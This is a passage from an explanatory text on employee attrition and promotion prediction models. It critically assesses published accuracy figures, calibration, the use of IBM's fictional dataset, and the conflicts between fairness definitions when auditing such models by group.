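Survival models estimate the hazard, the chance that someone leaves in the next month given that she is still there. Suppose the hazard is 2 percent a month in the first year of a job and 1 percent a month after that. A new employee has a 78 percent chance (0.98 to the 12th power) of staying through the first year. If she does, she has an 89 percent chance of staying through the second. An employee who was hired four months ago and is still there counts as someone who stayed for at least four months. Statisticians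 call her record censored because the data end before she leaves.

The most common survival model, the Cox model, starts with a baseline hazard that is the same for everyone and changes over time, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on each person's features. If a long wait for a raise increased the hazard by half, an employee's hazard in her second year would rise from 1 to 1.5 percent a month, and her chance of staying through that year would drop from 89 to 83 percent.

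Ke and Xu (2026), in *Integrating Textual Features with Survival Analysis for Predicting Employee Turnover*, applied survival models to 4,087 jobs listed on Maimai, a Chinese professional networking site, between 2020 and 2022. About 72 percent of the records were censored, meaning that the data did not show when the person left. The models used facts such as education and industry, along with what people posted on the site during the job. The researchers measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two employees leaves first. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.75, compared with about 0.73 without the text of the posts.

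That probably overstates how well the models predict. Ke and Xu split the jobs at random, so they tested the models on the same years they were trained on. They also counted each person's posts over the whole job. Someone who stays longer has more time to post, which may partly explain why frequent posters seemed less likely to leave. The model with text did worst in the first months of a job. At Ashford and St. Peter's, new staff were the most likely to leave, so those may be the months when an employer most wants a prediction.

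Survival models can also expose a weak result. *WELD* (2025) describes an attempt to predict who would leave from the emotions on employees' faces during their first 30 active days. Of the 27 employees, 14 left. A yes-or-no model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.79. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen leaver higher than a randomly chosen stayer, so 0.5 is again a coin toss. When the researchers treated the same task as a survival problem, the C-index was only 0.52. According to them, the first model had mostly picked up who had stayed long enough to be in the data. With so few people, luck could account for much of either figure, but the researchers were right to advise against using the method on its own.

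### Boosted trees and a transformer

Logistic regression gives each feature one weight for the whole workforce, so its weight for promotions can't reflect an exception like the one in HP's sales compensation team, where promotions without a significant pay rise were associated with leaving. Analysts could add a special term for the team, but only if they already knew about the exception.

A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether someone works in sales compensation, then whether they have had more than one promotion, then whether their pay rose by more than a certain amount. Each final group gets its own estimate. A tree can also represent a sudden jump, like the one at five miles from the hospital at Ashford and St. Peter's.

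One large tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. To avoid this, boosting combines many small trees. The software starts with the same estimate for everybody, builds a small tree to predict the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the estimates, and repeats the process with the remaining errors. Dana's final score is the starting estimate plus a few hundred small corrections. A random forest instead builds many trees separately on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues found this method most effective at the Italian company.

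The most elaborate of these models is the one Liu and Ge built to predict which IT workers would change employer. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It takes in 60 months of history for each person, in five streams:

- the employee's own background and past moves
- the company's size and finances
- the job, including its title, its location and the time spent with the employer
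- the companies that compete for the same staff
- people in similar jobs who have recently left

Liu and Ge identified competitors by building a network of companies, linked by the number of people who had moved between them. For each month in one stream, the transformer then uses a calculation called attention to set the weight of earlier months in all five streams. This could let it learn, for example, that a colleague's departure matters more when a competitor has just started hiring.

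The researchers trained the model to predict moves in the first half of 2015, adjusted its settings on the second half, and tested it on the first half of 2016. An employer would also have to use past data to predict future moves. The researchers tested simpler models in the same way. Of the 82,862 people in the test, 5,831 changed employer.

| Model | AUC | Leavers among the 100 highest scores |
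|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.630 | 34 |
| Cox survival model | 0.667 | 41 |
| Boosted trees | 0.696 | 43 |
| Earlier neural network for career paths | 0.691 | 55 |
| Liu and Ge's transformer | 0.704 | 64 |

The transformer does far better than boosted trees in the last column but almost the same on AUC, because its advantage is in finding a few people who are very likely to move. Choosing 100 people out of 82,862 is like choosing one person in a company of 800, and those 100 include only about 1 percent of the people who left. A recruiter with a whole industry to choose from may need only a short list of likely movers. But an employer that wants to know which of its own 800 people will resign needs the rest of the ranking, where the transformer improves little on boosted trees.

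Most of the useful information was about the employee. When Liu and Ge removed this data, the AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.607. Removing the data about competitors, or about people who had recently left, reduced it only to 0.700.

### What 95 percent accuracy can mean

In April 2019 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, had told CNBC that IBM could predict with 95 percent accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. IBM used the tool on its own staff of about 350,000 and also sold it to clients. Diane Gherson, the head of HR, said the tool used thousands of factors, including time in the job, pay comparisons and recent promotions. But Rometty did not explain how the model worked, and the newspaper did not define "accuracy" or report how many people usually left in six months.

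Accuracy normally means the share of all predictions that are right, counting leavers and stayers together. Suppose 5 percent of staff leave in the period, so a company of 1,000 loses 50 people. Very different models could all be 95 percent accurate.

| Model | People flagged | Leavers found | Stayers wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that nobody leaves | 0 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% |
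| Cautious | 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 | 95% |
| Bold | 90 | 45 of 50 | 45 | 95% |

Predicting that nobody will resign doesn't require a computer, and a resignation rate of 5 percent is realistic for some employers. At the Italian financial company, 309 of 5,767 people resigned, so that prediction would have been 94.6 percent accurate.

Rometty may have meant something more impressive, such as that the model was right about 95 percent of the leavers and 95 percent of the stayers. In a company of 2,000 with 100 leavers, that model would correctly flag 95 people. It would also wrongly flag 5 percent of the 1,900 who stayed, which is another 95, so half of the 190 people flagged would be stayers.

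Two other figures are more useful. Precision is the share of flagged employees who do leave, and the true positive rate is the share of leavers whom the model flagged. If IBM's 95 percent was its precision across a sizeable part of the workforce, the tool was far better than any model described here that has published results from a real employer. IBM did not publish the additional figure needed to settle this.

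Gherson gave one example. The system flagged a software engineer who had been promoted more slowly than three women from her university course who also worked at IBM. She got mentoring and more demanding assignments, and stayed. The example illustrates what such a system can detect, but she might have stayed anyway, and one case can't show how often the flags were right. Brian Kropp of the research firm Gartner, which had IBM as a client, told the newspaper that nobody quite knew how well these systems predicted departures. He still thought they were better than a manager's guess, which is plausible, but he gave no comparison.

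### HP's figure in people

HP gave more useful information than IBM did. The 40 percent of HP employees with the highest scores included 75 percent of those who would quit. The INFORMS article describes this as almost twice as good as guessing, which is fair because a random 40 percent of staff would include about 40 percent of the leavers. But the figure doesn't give the share of high scorers who quit, because that depends on the overall quit rate.

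In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 100 quit. The model flags 400 people, of whom 75 quit and 325 stay. Its precision is 19 percent, so a manager who assumed that a flagged employee would quit would be wrong about four times in five. Of the 600 people the model does not flag, 25 quit.

If 200 people quit instead, the model still flags 400, but now 150 of them quit and 250 stay. The precision has doubled to 38 percent, although the model is no better at telling leavers from stayers. Precision would fall if a company built a model in a call centre with high turnover and then used it in an accounts department where people rarely leave. A much larger share of the people it flagged would have no plans to go.

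At HP, 40 percent of the workforce was more than 130,000 people, too many for managers to treat each as an urgent case. A higher threshold would have made the list shorter and probably more precise, but would have missed more leavers.

The INFORMS article gives no AUC, but the same figures allow a rough estimate. With 100 leavers in 1,000, the flagged group contains 75 percent of the leavers and 36 percent of the stayers, for an AUC of about 0.7. This is close to what Liu and Ge's transformer achieved with data from five years later. The AUC would be somewhat higher if the scores also ranked people usefully within the flagged and unflagged groups. The article also doesn't make clear whether HP checked its figures on people who quit after the model was built.

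### Calibration and change

A manager who sees a score of 43 percent will probably read it as a 43 percent chance that the employee will leave. That reading is correct only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 43 percent of employees who score around 43 percent leave.

AUC doesn't measure whether scores match people's true chances of leaving, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If three people's true chances are 5, 10 and 20 percent, a model that gives them 25, 50 and 80 percent has ranked them perfectly. But with a threshold of 30 percent, it would flag two people whom an accurate model would not.

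A common training method makes the problem worse. Leavers are usually a small minority, so a model can do well on its training data by predicting that everyone will stay. Many researchers therefore use SMOTE, which creates artificial leavers by blending the records of real ones until half the training records are leavers. If only 10 percent of employees actually leave, the model's predicted odds of leaving will be about nine times too high, and a score of 43 percent may mean a real chance of about 8 percent.

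Analysts can adjust the scores to bring them closer to observed outcomes. Pavithran and Vadivel (2026), in *Explainable attrition risk scoring for managerial retention decisions in human resource analytics*, did this with a method that amounts to a second logistic regression whose only feature is the raw score. They checked the result with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance and what happened (1 for leaving, 0 for staying). Lower is better, and theirs fell from 0.039 to 0.035. But a low Brier score can mislead in the same way as high accuracy. If 10 percent of staff leave and a model gives everybody a score of 10 percent, its Brier score is only 0.09, even though it can't distinguish those who will leave from those who will stay.

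Good calibration doesn't last, because the reasons people leave change. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues point to the unusual number of resignations after the Covid-19 pandemic and to people's experience of remote work. A model that learned in 2019 that a long commute predicts leaving would still have raised Dana's score in 2021, even if she was working from home.

Liu and Ge's test was fairly easy in this respect, because the share of people who moved was similar in the three half-years they used for training, adjustment and testing (7.4, 7.9 and 7.0 percent). Their results don't show how well the transformer would have predicted moves in a year like 2020.

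An employer can watch for such changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a method based on a running total. In each period, the analyst calculates how much better the outcomes fit a model that has lost its calibration than one that has kept it, and adds the result to the total. When the total crosses a limit, the analyst recalibrates the model. For example, if 100 employees each have a score of 20 percent, about 20 should leave. A total of 24 departures may well be due to chance, but 35 almost certainly would not be.

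The method was demonstrated on image classification, where the right answer can be available quickly. An employer that predicts resignations over twelve months has to wait a year to learn whether its scores were right, and by then it has already used them.

### Fictional employees and real ones

A large share of the research on attrition models uses data about fictional employees. IBM published one such dataset, with 1,470 employees, to demonstrate its software. tidymodels' *Job attrition*, the documentation for a copy distributed with statistical software, quotes IBM's description: "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists". According to Hugging Face's *retainiq data*, a description of the dataset for a course, 237 of the employees leave and 1,233 stay. A model that predicts nobody will leave is therefore 83.9 percent accurate on this dataset.

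Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics*, explain that legal rules and the need to protect employees' privacy and companies' strategies keep real personnel records out of public view. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues say that academics are often forced to use artificial data as a result. IBM's artificial dataset is free and tidy, with no missing values, so it's good for learning how to build a model.

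A test on IBM's data can't show whether the model works on real employees. If overtime predicts leaving in these data, that is because somebody at IBM wrote them that way. The records are also a snapshot with no departure dates, so nobody can train a model on one year and test it on the next. Li (2023), in *A transformer-based deep learning framework to predict employee attrition*, acknowledged that nobody had evaluated models of this type under real-world conditions, but also used IBM's data to test another one.

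The practice has continued. In January 2026, Pavithran and Vadivel used the dataset, reported an AUC of 0.97 and called their system "deployment-ready". They list how many years each employee "has been with IBM" among the features, and mention only in the limitations section that the employees are synthetic. Alyousef, Khan and Sattar used the same dataset in February 2026 in *A Hybrid Predictive Model for Employee Turnover*.

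Pavithran and Vadivel's AUC may be too high even for the fictional employees in their data. When they compared their two leading models, they calculated the AUC on data to which SMOTE had already added artificial leavers. These are blends of other leavers, so some of the test cases would have closely resembled records the model had learned from. The winning model's AUC averaged 0.97 in that comparison, the same as the headline result.

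Yin and colleagues avoided this by adding artificial leavers only to the training data. They also disclosed the source of their records from the start. It was a version of IBM's dataset in which someone had changed the job titles to hospital ones and altered some of the outcomes. Their model's AUC was 0.93.

Results from real workforces are much lower. Pavithran and Vadivel's review of earlier research includes several studies of IBM's data with accuracies between 87 and 95 percent. It also includes a 2023 study in which Aggarwal and Goyal tested a model on more than 8,000 employees in financial services and found it was between 61 and 67 percent accurate over three months. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because accuracy depends so much on the base rate, but one would expect accuracy to be lower for a real workforce.

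*Predicting Employee Turnover* describes a study by Crunchr, which sells people analytics software, and Delft University of Technology. They used monthly HR data from a large employer, built dozens of features, and judged the models by precision and the true positive rate instead of accuracy. The results stopped improving at a certain point, however they adjusted the models. This finding is more believable because Crunchr had a commercial reason to report the opposite.

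It is still hard to find studies published in 2025 or 2026 that use one employer's records to predict a later period and also report calibration. A systematic review now under way may find more. Its protocol, *Prediction models for nurse turnover*, excludes studies that measure only the intention to leave, but it requires only one measure of model performance, so some of the included studies may not report calibration.

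In the best evidence from real people so far, the AUC is around 0.65 to 0.7. Liu and Ge's transformer reached 0.70 on career profiles. Milsom and colleagues reached 0.65 with staff records at Ashford and St. Peter's, which one of the paper's reviewers called modest. An AUC of 0.65 means that when the model compares an employee who is about to leave with one who will stay, it gives the wrong one the higher score about a third of the time.

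## Unequal error rates in attrition scores

An AUC of 0.65 describes the workforce as a whole. A model with that figure may rank men fairly well and women hardly better than chance, or it may wrongly flag young staff far more often than older staff. Analysts have to calculate the errors for each group separately to detect such differences. They can then compare the groups in several ways, and two reasonable comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

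### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of every group. If it flags 15 percent of men, it must flag 15 percent of women. An employer can check this on the day it runs the model, because the definition doesn't depend on who later leaves. For the same reason, a model can satisfy it while predicting poorly for one group. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a trick called masking, in which a decision-maker chooses carefully from one group and at random from another so that the shares match. An attrition model would satisfy demographic parity if it flagged men on good evidence and the same share of women at random.

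Under equalised odds, the model must wrongly flag the same share of men and women among employees who stay (equal false positive rates) and correctly flag the same share of each among those who leave (equal true positive rates). A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

Equal precision means that flagged employees leave at the same rate in each group. If 40 percent of the men the model flags later leave, so do 40 percent of the women it flags. Otherwise, a manager would have to interpret the same flag differently for men and women.

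### Why the definitions conflict

When groups leave at different rates, satisfying all three is almost always mathematically impossible. In a group of *N* employees, the base rate *p* is the share who leave.

- The model correctly flags true positive rate × *p* × *N* leavers.
- It wrongly flags false positive rate × (1 − *p*) × *N* stayers.

Precision is the share of all these flags that are correct. So for every leaver with a flag, there are (1 − precision) / precision stayers with one. At a precision of 40 percent, that is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 stayers for each leaver. This gives:

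False positive rate × (1 − *p*) = true positive rate × *p* × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* leaves:

False positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, and when it does, the false positive rates must differ too. Suppose the model has a precision of 40 percent and a true positive rate of 60 percent in both groups.

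| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leavers | 100 | 200 |
| Leavers flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Stayers flagged | 90 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 90 of 900 = 10% | 180 of 800 = 22.5% |
| Share of group flagged | 15% | 30% |

An employee in group B who has no intention of leaving is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar employee in group A. The employer could require a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups. If the model could still flag 120 of group B's leavers, it would wrongly flag only 80 stayers there, and equalised odds would hold. But precision in group B would rise to 60 percent, so flagged employees there would be more likely to leave than those flagged in group A. Demographic parity would also fail, because the model would flag 15 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

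The formula also shows that a model can satisfy both equalised odds and equal precision if the groups leave at the same rate, or if its precision is 100 percent, meaning it raises no false flags. No attrition model with published results comes near that precision. Even a perfect model would violate demographic parity here, because it would flag 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released data showing that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as risky more often than white defendants. The developers replied that the scores were well calibrated. In *There Are No Colorblind Models in a Colorful World*, Anderson, Bjarnadóttir and Ross (2021) explain that both sides could be right, and apply the same reasoning to employees.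 Where most past managers were men, a well-built model for predicting future managers will wrongly pick more men and overlook more of the women who deserve the job.

All these rates also depend on the threshold. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a test at one threshold can mislead if the organisation later changes the threshold. An employer that flags 5 percent of staff in a quiet year and 20 percent in a hiring boom would need to test its model at both thresholds.

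### Where unequal errors come from

Different base rates are enough to cause unequal errors, even if every score is right. At Ashford and St. Peter's, new staff were the most likely to leave. Suppose a model gives everyone in their first year a score of 50 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and these scores are right for people of every age. The employer flags anyone above 30 percent. Of its 1,000 employees under 30, 300 are in their first year, compared with 100 of its 1,000 older employees.

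The model wrongly flags 150 of the 780 younger employees who stay (19 percent) and 50 of the 860 older employees who stay (6 percent). It misses 32 percent of the younger employees who leave and 64 percent of the older ones. The error rates differ even though nobody made a mistake in building the model and its precision is 50 percent for both groups.

Proxies can add another kind of error, because the same fact may predict leaving more strongly in one group than in another. Commuting distance, for example, can be a proxy for ethnicity. In the three-feature model that gave Dana her score of 43 percent, each kilometre from home added 0.02 to the log-odds of leaving. If most of a company's Bangladeshi employees live in a district 20 km further out than their colleagues, the model adds 0.4 to the log-odds of each of them, which would raise a score of 17 percent to 23 percent. The increase is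 accurate if the longer journey makes them leave as often as it does other people. But they may have a direct train, or fewer offers from employers closer to home, and then the extra six points produce false flags. The model would not correct this, because its weight for distance was based mostly on other people. Such a difference between groups is realistic, since distance mattered less for doctors than for other staff at Ashford and St. Peter's.

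Leave can have the same effect through a feature that doesn't record it. A woman who is on maternity leave during the annual pay round may go two years without a raise. Her record then looks like that of a colleague whose manager passed her over for a raise, although their situations are different.

Small groups get less accurate scores because most modelling software maximises overall accuracy, which gives the largest group the most influence on the model. Suppose a company of 1,000 has 50 disabled employees, five of whom leave each year. If disabled people at this company tend to leave for their own reasons, such as a refused request for equipment, the model can be trained on only five cases a year that might show this. Five cases are also too few to measure the model's errors. If it correctly flags three of the five leavers, its true positive rate is 60 percent, but the long-run rate could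 plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. The groups get smaller still when analysts combine traits, for instance to check for errors affecting black women that separate figures for sex and race would hide.

Anderson and colleagues give an example in which a model for choosing management trainees is 100 percent accurate for non-binary employees. The company had never recorded anyone as non-binary, so there was nobody in that group for the model to get wrong. They also point out that an employer can't go back and hire a more diverse workforce to fill gaps in its data, the way researchers can collect more photographs when their skin cancer software fails on dark skin.

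The label is the hardest source of error to detect. HR records "resigned" whether someone left for a better job or because her manager bullied her, so a resignation can be a poor measure of what the employee wanted to do. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a similar problem in American health care, where a model used patients' past spending to predict their future spending, which was a poor measure of illness. African-Americans had been spending less on care than white patients, so they were sicker at any given score, and white patients received more of the extra help.

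Suppose women in one department keep resigning because of how its manager treats them. A model that gives the remaining women high scores is correct by the usual measures, since many of them do leave. All three definitions of fairness use the employer's own flags and labels, so none of them can reveal the mistreatment. Senior managers may conclude that women in that department lack commitment. If the employer replaces the manager, the women may stop leaving, but the model will keep flagging them until enough new records replace the old ones, so the mistreated women would also have the most false flags.

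### Seven tools and 237 fictional leavers

Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis in business administration, compared the errors that automated machine-learning (AutoML) tools make about men and women. These tools choose and adjust a model automatically, so an HR department could build an attrition score without a data scientist. Of the eight tools Narayanan picked, one would not run because of bugs. The other seven each built a model from several HR datasets, including IBM's 1,470 fictional employees. The table gives the gaps between men and women in the attrition predictions, in percentage points, and Narayanan's verdict on each tool.

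| Tool | Share flagged | True positive rate | Equalised odds | Precision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 1.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Fair |
| FLAML | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 | Fair |
| PyCaret | 0.4 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 | Fair |
| H2O | 4.0 | 0.3 | 13.4 | 13.5 | Partially biased |
| RapidMiner | 0.1 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 | Partially biased |
| DataRobot | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 13.3 | Fair |
| Dataiku | 5.1 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 23.2 | Highly biased |

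Whether Dataiku counts as fair depends on the metric. Its gaps in the share flagged and in the true positive rate are both within the 10 points that Narayanan counts as fair, and only the precision gap is large enough to count as highly biased. The equalised odds figure also depends on how the gaps are combined. Narayanan adds the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, while Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, takes the larger of the two. By Tomar's method, Dataiku's figure would fall from 17.5 to 9.4, which would be fair on Narayanan's scale.

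The small gaps at the top of the table are less reassuring than they look. AutoGluon found every leaver and FLAML about 98 percent, far more than any model has found among real staff. Narayanan lists the steps of the test but doesn't mention setting any employees aside for it, so the tools may have been tested on the same people they were trained on. A model that finds every leaver in a test has no gap in its true positive rates there, even if it would have one with new employees. The tools with more believable results, such as DataRobot, which found 54 percent of the men who left and 57 percent of the women, had larger gaps.

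Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Subtracting H2O's gap in true positive rates from its equalised odds gap leaves a gap of about 13 points in false positive rates, with more false flags for men. About 84 percent of the employees stay, so this alone should produce a gap of roughly 11 points in the share flagged, but the gap in the table is 4 points. For both H2O and AutoGluon, the equalised odds gap is almost identical to the precision gap, so the same number may have been entered in both columns by mistake.

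Chance could explain much of the rest. Suppose 90 of the 237 leavers are women, and a model finds a little over half of all leavers regardless of sex. If the test used all 237, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Dataiku's 9.4 points about one time in six. With only a fifth of them in the test, much larger gaps would be common.

The employees are fictional, so even a flawless test could not show whether the seven tools would wrongly flag more women than men at a real hospital or bank.

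Narayanan's review of the tools found that none explicitly pointed out input variables that might be proxies, and none displayed a warning even when a model had serious gaps. DataRobot and Dataiku had by far the most features for examining bias, including charts that compare groups, yet Dataiku had the largest gaps on the attrition data. Such charts can help reduce unequal errors only if someone looks at them and rebuilds the model.

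### Real employees

There appears to be no public audit that reports an attrition model's false positive and true positive rates by group for real employees.

The closest study is Speer (2021), *Empirical attrition modelling and discrimination*, which used field data to show how to test an attrition model for adverse impact, meaning a difference in scores that puts one group at a disadvantage. The model had an adverse impact, but revisions reduced it, and the revised model still predicted attrition about as well. This suggests that an employer can sometimes reduce a difference between groups with little loss of validity. But adverse impact, like demographic parity, concerns how groups score, so a model without it can still make many more mistakes about one group than another.

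Vendors have published more about match scores, which rate how well a person's skills and experience fit a job. The audit firm BABL AI examined one such model, made by the software company Eightfold, which employers may use to rank outside applicants and their own employees seeking promotion. The scores run from 0 to 5, and the audit compared how often people in each group scored above the median. On a similar measure, Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, the company's own account of its testing, gives figures of 62.8 percent for women and 60.5 percent for men. Both comparisons are again of scores alone, so they don't show whether people with high scores did well in the job or whether those with low scores would have.

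Attrition models ought to be easier to audit for errors than match scores. Nobody can observe how a rejected candidate would have performed, but an employer knows a year later who has left. (This only works cleanly if managers have not acted on the scores in the meantime, since a raise may have kept some of the leavers.)

### Which mistake does the harm

Makhlouf and colleagues argue that which error is worse depends on the decision. When a bank grants loans, fairness to applicants depends more on approving everyone who deserves one than on rejecting everyone who doesn't. When a company fires people, in their view, wrongly firing someone matters more than missing some poor performers. An attrition score is unusual because employers can use it for either kind of decision, to give employees a benefit or to penalize them.

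If the manager withholds training from flagged employees, the people treated unfairly are those who would have stayed, so the employer should compare false positive rates. In the example above, 22.5 percent of the stayers in group B would lose training that they would have used, compared with 10 percent in group A. Leavers whom the model misses lose nothing, because the company still pays for their training.

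Now suppose that each flag brings a $2,000 retention bonus. Leavers in either group whom the model misses get no offer, so the true positive rate matters more. False flags matter too, since each one gives $2,000 to somebody who was going to stay anyway. Group B gets 300 bonuses and group A gets 150. That could be unfair to group A if its members leave less often because they have fewer alternatives. A woman who has to live near her elderly parents may be no happier in her job than a colleague who could move anywhere, but she would get less money because she is less likely to leave. An employer that hands out benefits by attrition score should therefore also look at demographic parity, despite its faults.

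The employer may not know which case applies, because two managers can respond to the same flag in opposite ways. A test that covers only the use the designers intended would miss the opposite use.

### Dropping features, moving thresholds and reweighting

Leaving traits such as sex and ethnicity out of the model is the simplest remedy, but it rarely works. Makhlouf and colleagues say that in almost all situations other features carry the same information. Anderson and colleagues show this with a hypothetical model of who would be promoted, built from federal personnel records on about 5,800 employees in the IT department of the United States Veterans Administration, roughly 75 percent of them men. The model did not use gender, but it still chose men for a management course at a much higher rate than women.

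When Anderson and colleagues added gender to the model, they found that men had 23 percent higher odds of promotion than similar women. They considered other explanations that an employer would have to rule out, such as a missing feature or a lack of childcare, but assumed for the example that the difference was bias. They then raised each woman's score to cancel the difference. The corrected model selected 9.3 percent of the women and 10.1 percent of the men. They did not force these rates to be equal, and they attributed the remaining gap to differences in the employees' other characteristics.

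This correction suits promotions better than attrition, because a promotion is a manager's decision and may have been biased. If women in a department really did resign more often, lowering their scores would equalise how often men and women are flagged, but make the predictions less accurate. It would also hide the department's problem from anyone who might fix it.

An employer can also drop the proxies. Analysts can find them by training a second model to predict, say, ethnicity from the remaining features and checking which ones it relies on. How much accuracy is lost depends on the feature. Dropping distance from home would probably make predictions less accurate at Ashford and St. Peter's, where it was among the most useful features, but Speer's result suggests that the loss can also be small. There is a good case for dropping a feature as sensitive as sickness absence even if the predictions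 become somewhat less accurate.

A second remedy is to keep the model and set a separate threshold for each group. If younger staff get too many false flags, the employer can require a higher score before flagging them. It will then miss more of the younger staff who leave. It will also treat two employees with identical records differently because of their ages, which may itself be unlawful.

Matching both the false positive and true positive rates for men and women is harder. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 10 percent, a model finds 60 percent of the men who leave but only 45 percent of the women who leave, because it has learned less about women. Lowering the threshold for women would find more of those who leave, but it would also falsely flag more of those who stay. The employer can only match both rates by making the model worse for men, for instance by replacing some of their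 flags with flags on randomly chosen men.

Tomar used United States census data from 2018 to 2022 to measure how setting separate thresholds to equalise the odds affects accuracy in four prediction tasks, including income and employment. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, both for the population as a whole and for whichever combination of race and sex the model served worst. The losses were smaller, at 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively, on a measure that weights positive and negative cases equally. Tomar calls this levelling down, because the gaps shrank while the predictions got worse for everyone. When the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in only 1.7 percent of cases.

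Those predictions were not about employees, so the loss might be smaller or larger for an attrition model. How much the loss matters to staff depends on how the employer uses the flags. If flagged employees get bonuses, a model that finds fewer leavers in every group helps nobody. If flagged employees lose training, staff would mind missed leavers much less than extra false flags.

Reweighting, a third remedy, changes how much each past record counts in training. In the example of groups A and B, 15 percent of the 2,000 employees leave. Each of group A's 100 leavers would count as 1.5 people, and each of group B's 200 as 0.75, so that each group has a weighted total of 150 leavers. The stayers get weights as well, to keep each group's total at 1,000. The model is then less likely to treat features typical of group B as signs of leaving.

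In Tomar's tests, reweighting and another method that alters the training data did less damage than separate thresholds. When these two methods narrowed a gap by race or sex, they made matters worse for some combination of race and sex in 30 to 36 percent of cases. The figure was 55 percent for simply rerunning the ordinary model with a different random sample, and 94 percent for separate thresholds.

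Reweighting is therefore the better of the two to try first, but the formula still applies. If group B really leaves twice as often, a model trained as if it did not will tend to score its members too low, and a 20 percent score will no longer mean the same in both groups. Anderson and colleagues also suggest training a separate model for each group when different things predict success in each, but with a few dozen leavers in the smaller group, there would be little data to train its model on. They recommend more human judgement in such cases.

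### Testing without demographic data

All of these tests and remedies require data on who belongs to which group, and employers often don't have it. People may decline to state their ethnicity or disability, and some employers never ask. Eightfold's comparison of men and women excluded 74,997,062 records, about three-quarters of the total, because the person's gender was unknown. The remaining 23.8 million are enough for a precise calculation, but the result could still be misleading if people who expect unfair treatment are less likely to state their gender.

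To test the effect of missing group labels, Tomar hid between 20 and 100 percent of them from the software. With partial labels, the choice of the best remedy was fairly robust. Across all the tests, hiding labels changed the choice in 37 percent of comparisons, while rerunning the whole audit with complete labels changed it in 54 percent. The rerun also drew different samples, so this comparison makes the choice look somewhat more robust than it may be. With no labels, the remedies that depended on them produced the same predictions as the ordinary model. Tomar measured the results using the full set of labels, which an employer with gaps in its records would not have. Such an employer may be able to build a fairer model but be unable to tell whether it is fairer.

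Guessing missing traits is a poor substitute for having the data. Liu and Ge's software inferred gender from first names, which is less accurate for some nationalities than for others. The guesses would therefore be worst for some of the groups an employer most needs to check.

An employer that asks employees about their sexuality and disabilities, to show that its model does not discriminate, has to hold a list of who is gay or disabled. Those employees have to trust that no manager will see it. The employer can reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the list from the team that builds the model. A separate team or an outside auditor can match the traits to the scores and outcomes, and report only the error rates for each group.

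Error rates for a very small group can reveal too much about its members. If one of an employer's four Sikh employees leaves and the employer reports a true positive rate of 100 percent for Sikhs, colleagues can work out that the model had flagged that person. The employer would do better to withhold the figure and say that it could not test the model for that group.

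## Promotion scores learned from past promotions

A promotion model is trained on decisions made by a manager or a committee, whereas an attrition model is trained on employees' own resignations. The promotion model therefore learns which employees the company has promoted, and they may not be the ones who deserved it or would have done the higher job best.

Suppose the directors at Dana's company have always chosen supervisors from the sales office, because those are the people they know. A model trained on those promotions would give Dana, who works in payroll, a low score. The score would be accurate, since these directors are unlikely to promote her. Even a model that predicted all their decisions correctly would reproduce their preference for sales staff.

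### What the model predicts

Analysts build a promotion model the same way as an attrition model, but label each past employee "promoted" or "not promoted". They first have to decide what counts as a promotion. In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) counted a change of job title as a promotion if either the new title paid more on average or the employee's own salary rose by more than 5 percent. Under that rule, a web developer who becomes lead web developer has been promoted. A stricter rule would change the labels and therefore the scores.

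"Not promoted" is an even vaguer label. It covers an employee whom a committee rejected, one who turned down an offer, and one who was ready in a year when no post was open. Benson and colleagues had no data on offers, and many employers' records probably lack them too, so a model treats all these employees as examples of people who don't get promoted.

A feature can also predict promotion without having much to do with ability. Srivastava and colleagues found that employees who wrote emails like their coworkers' were more likely to be promoted. A model could use that pattern even if those employees were no better as managers.

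Accuracy is misleading here, as it is for attrition, because promotions are rare. The retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied had 8,964 promotions in 900,209 monthly records, so a model that always predicted no promotion would be 99 percent accurate over a month and about 88 percent over a year. An accuracy above 90 percent therefore means little without the base rate. *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization* (Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius, 2024) includes a sample with equal numbers of promoted and unpromoted employees, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model was right 65.5 percent of the time, even on the data used to fit it.

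Mistakes are also harder to notice in a promotion score than in an attrition score. If Dana has a low attrition score and then resigns, her employer finds out the model was wrong. If a committee sees a low promotion score and passes her over, the outcome matches the prediction. Her record then becomes another "not promoted" example in the next year's training data.

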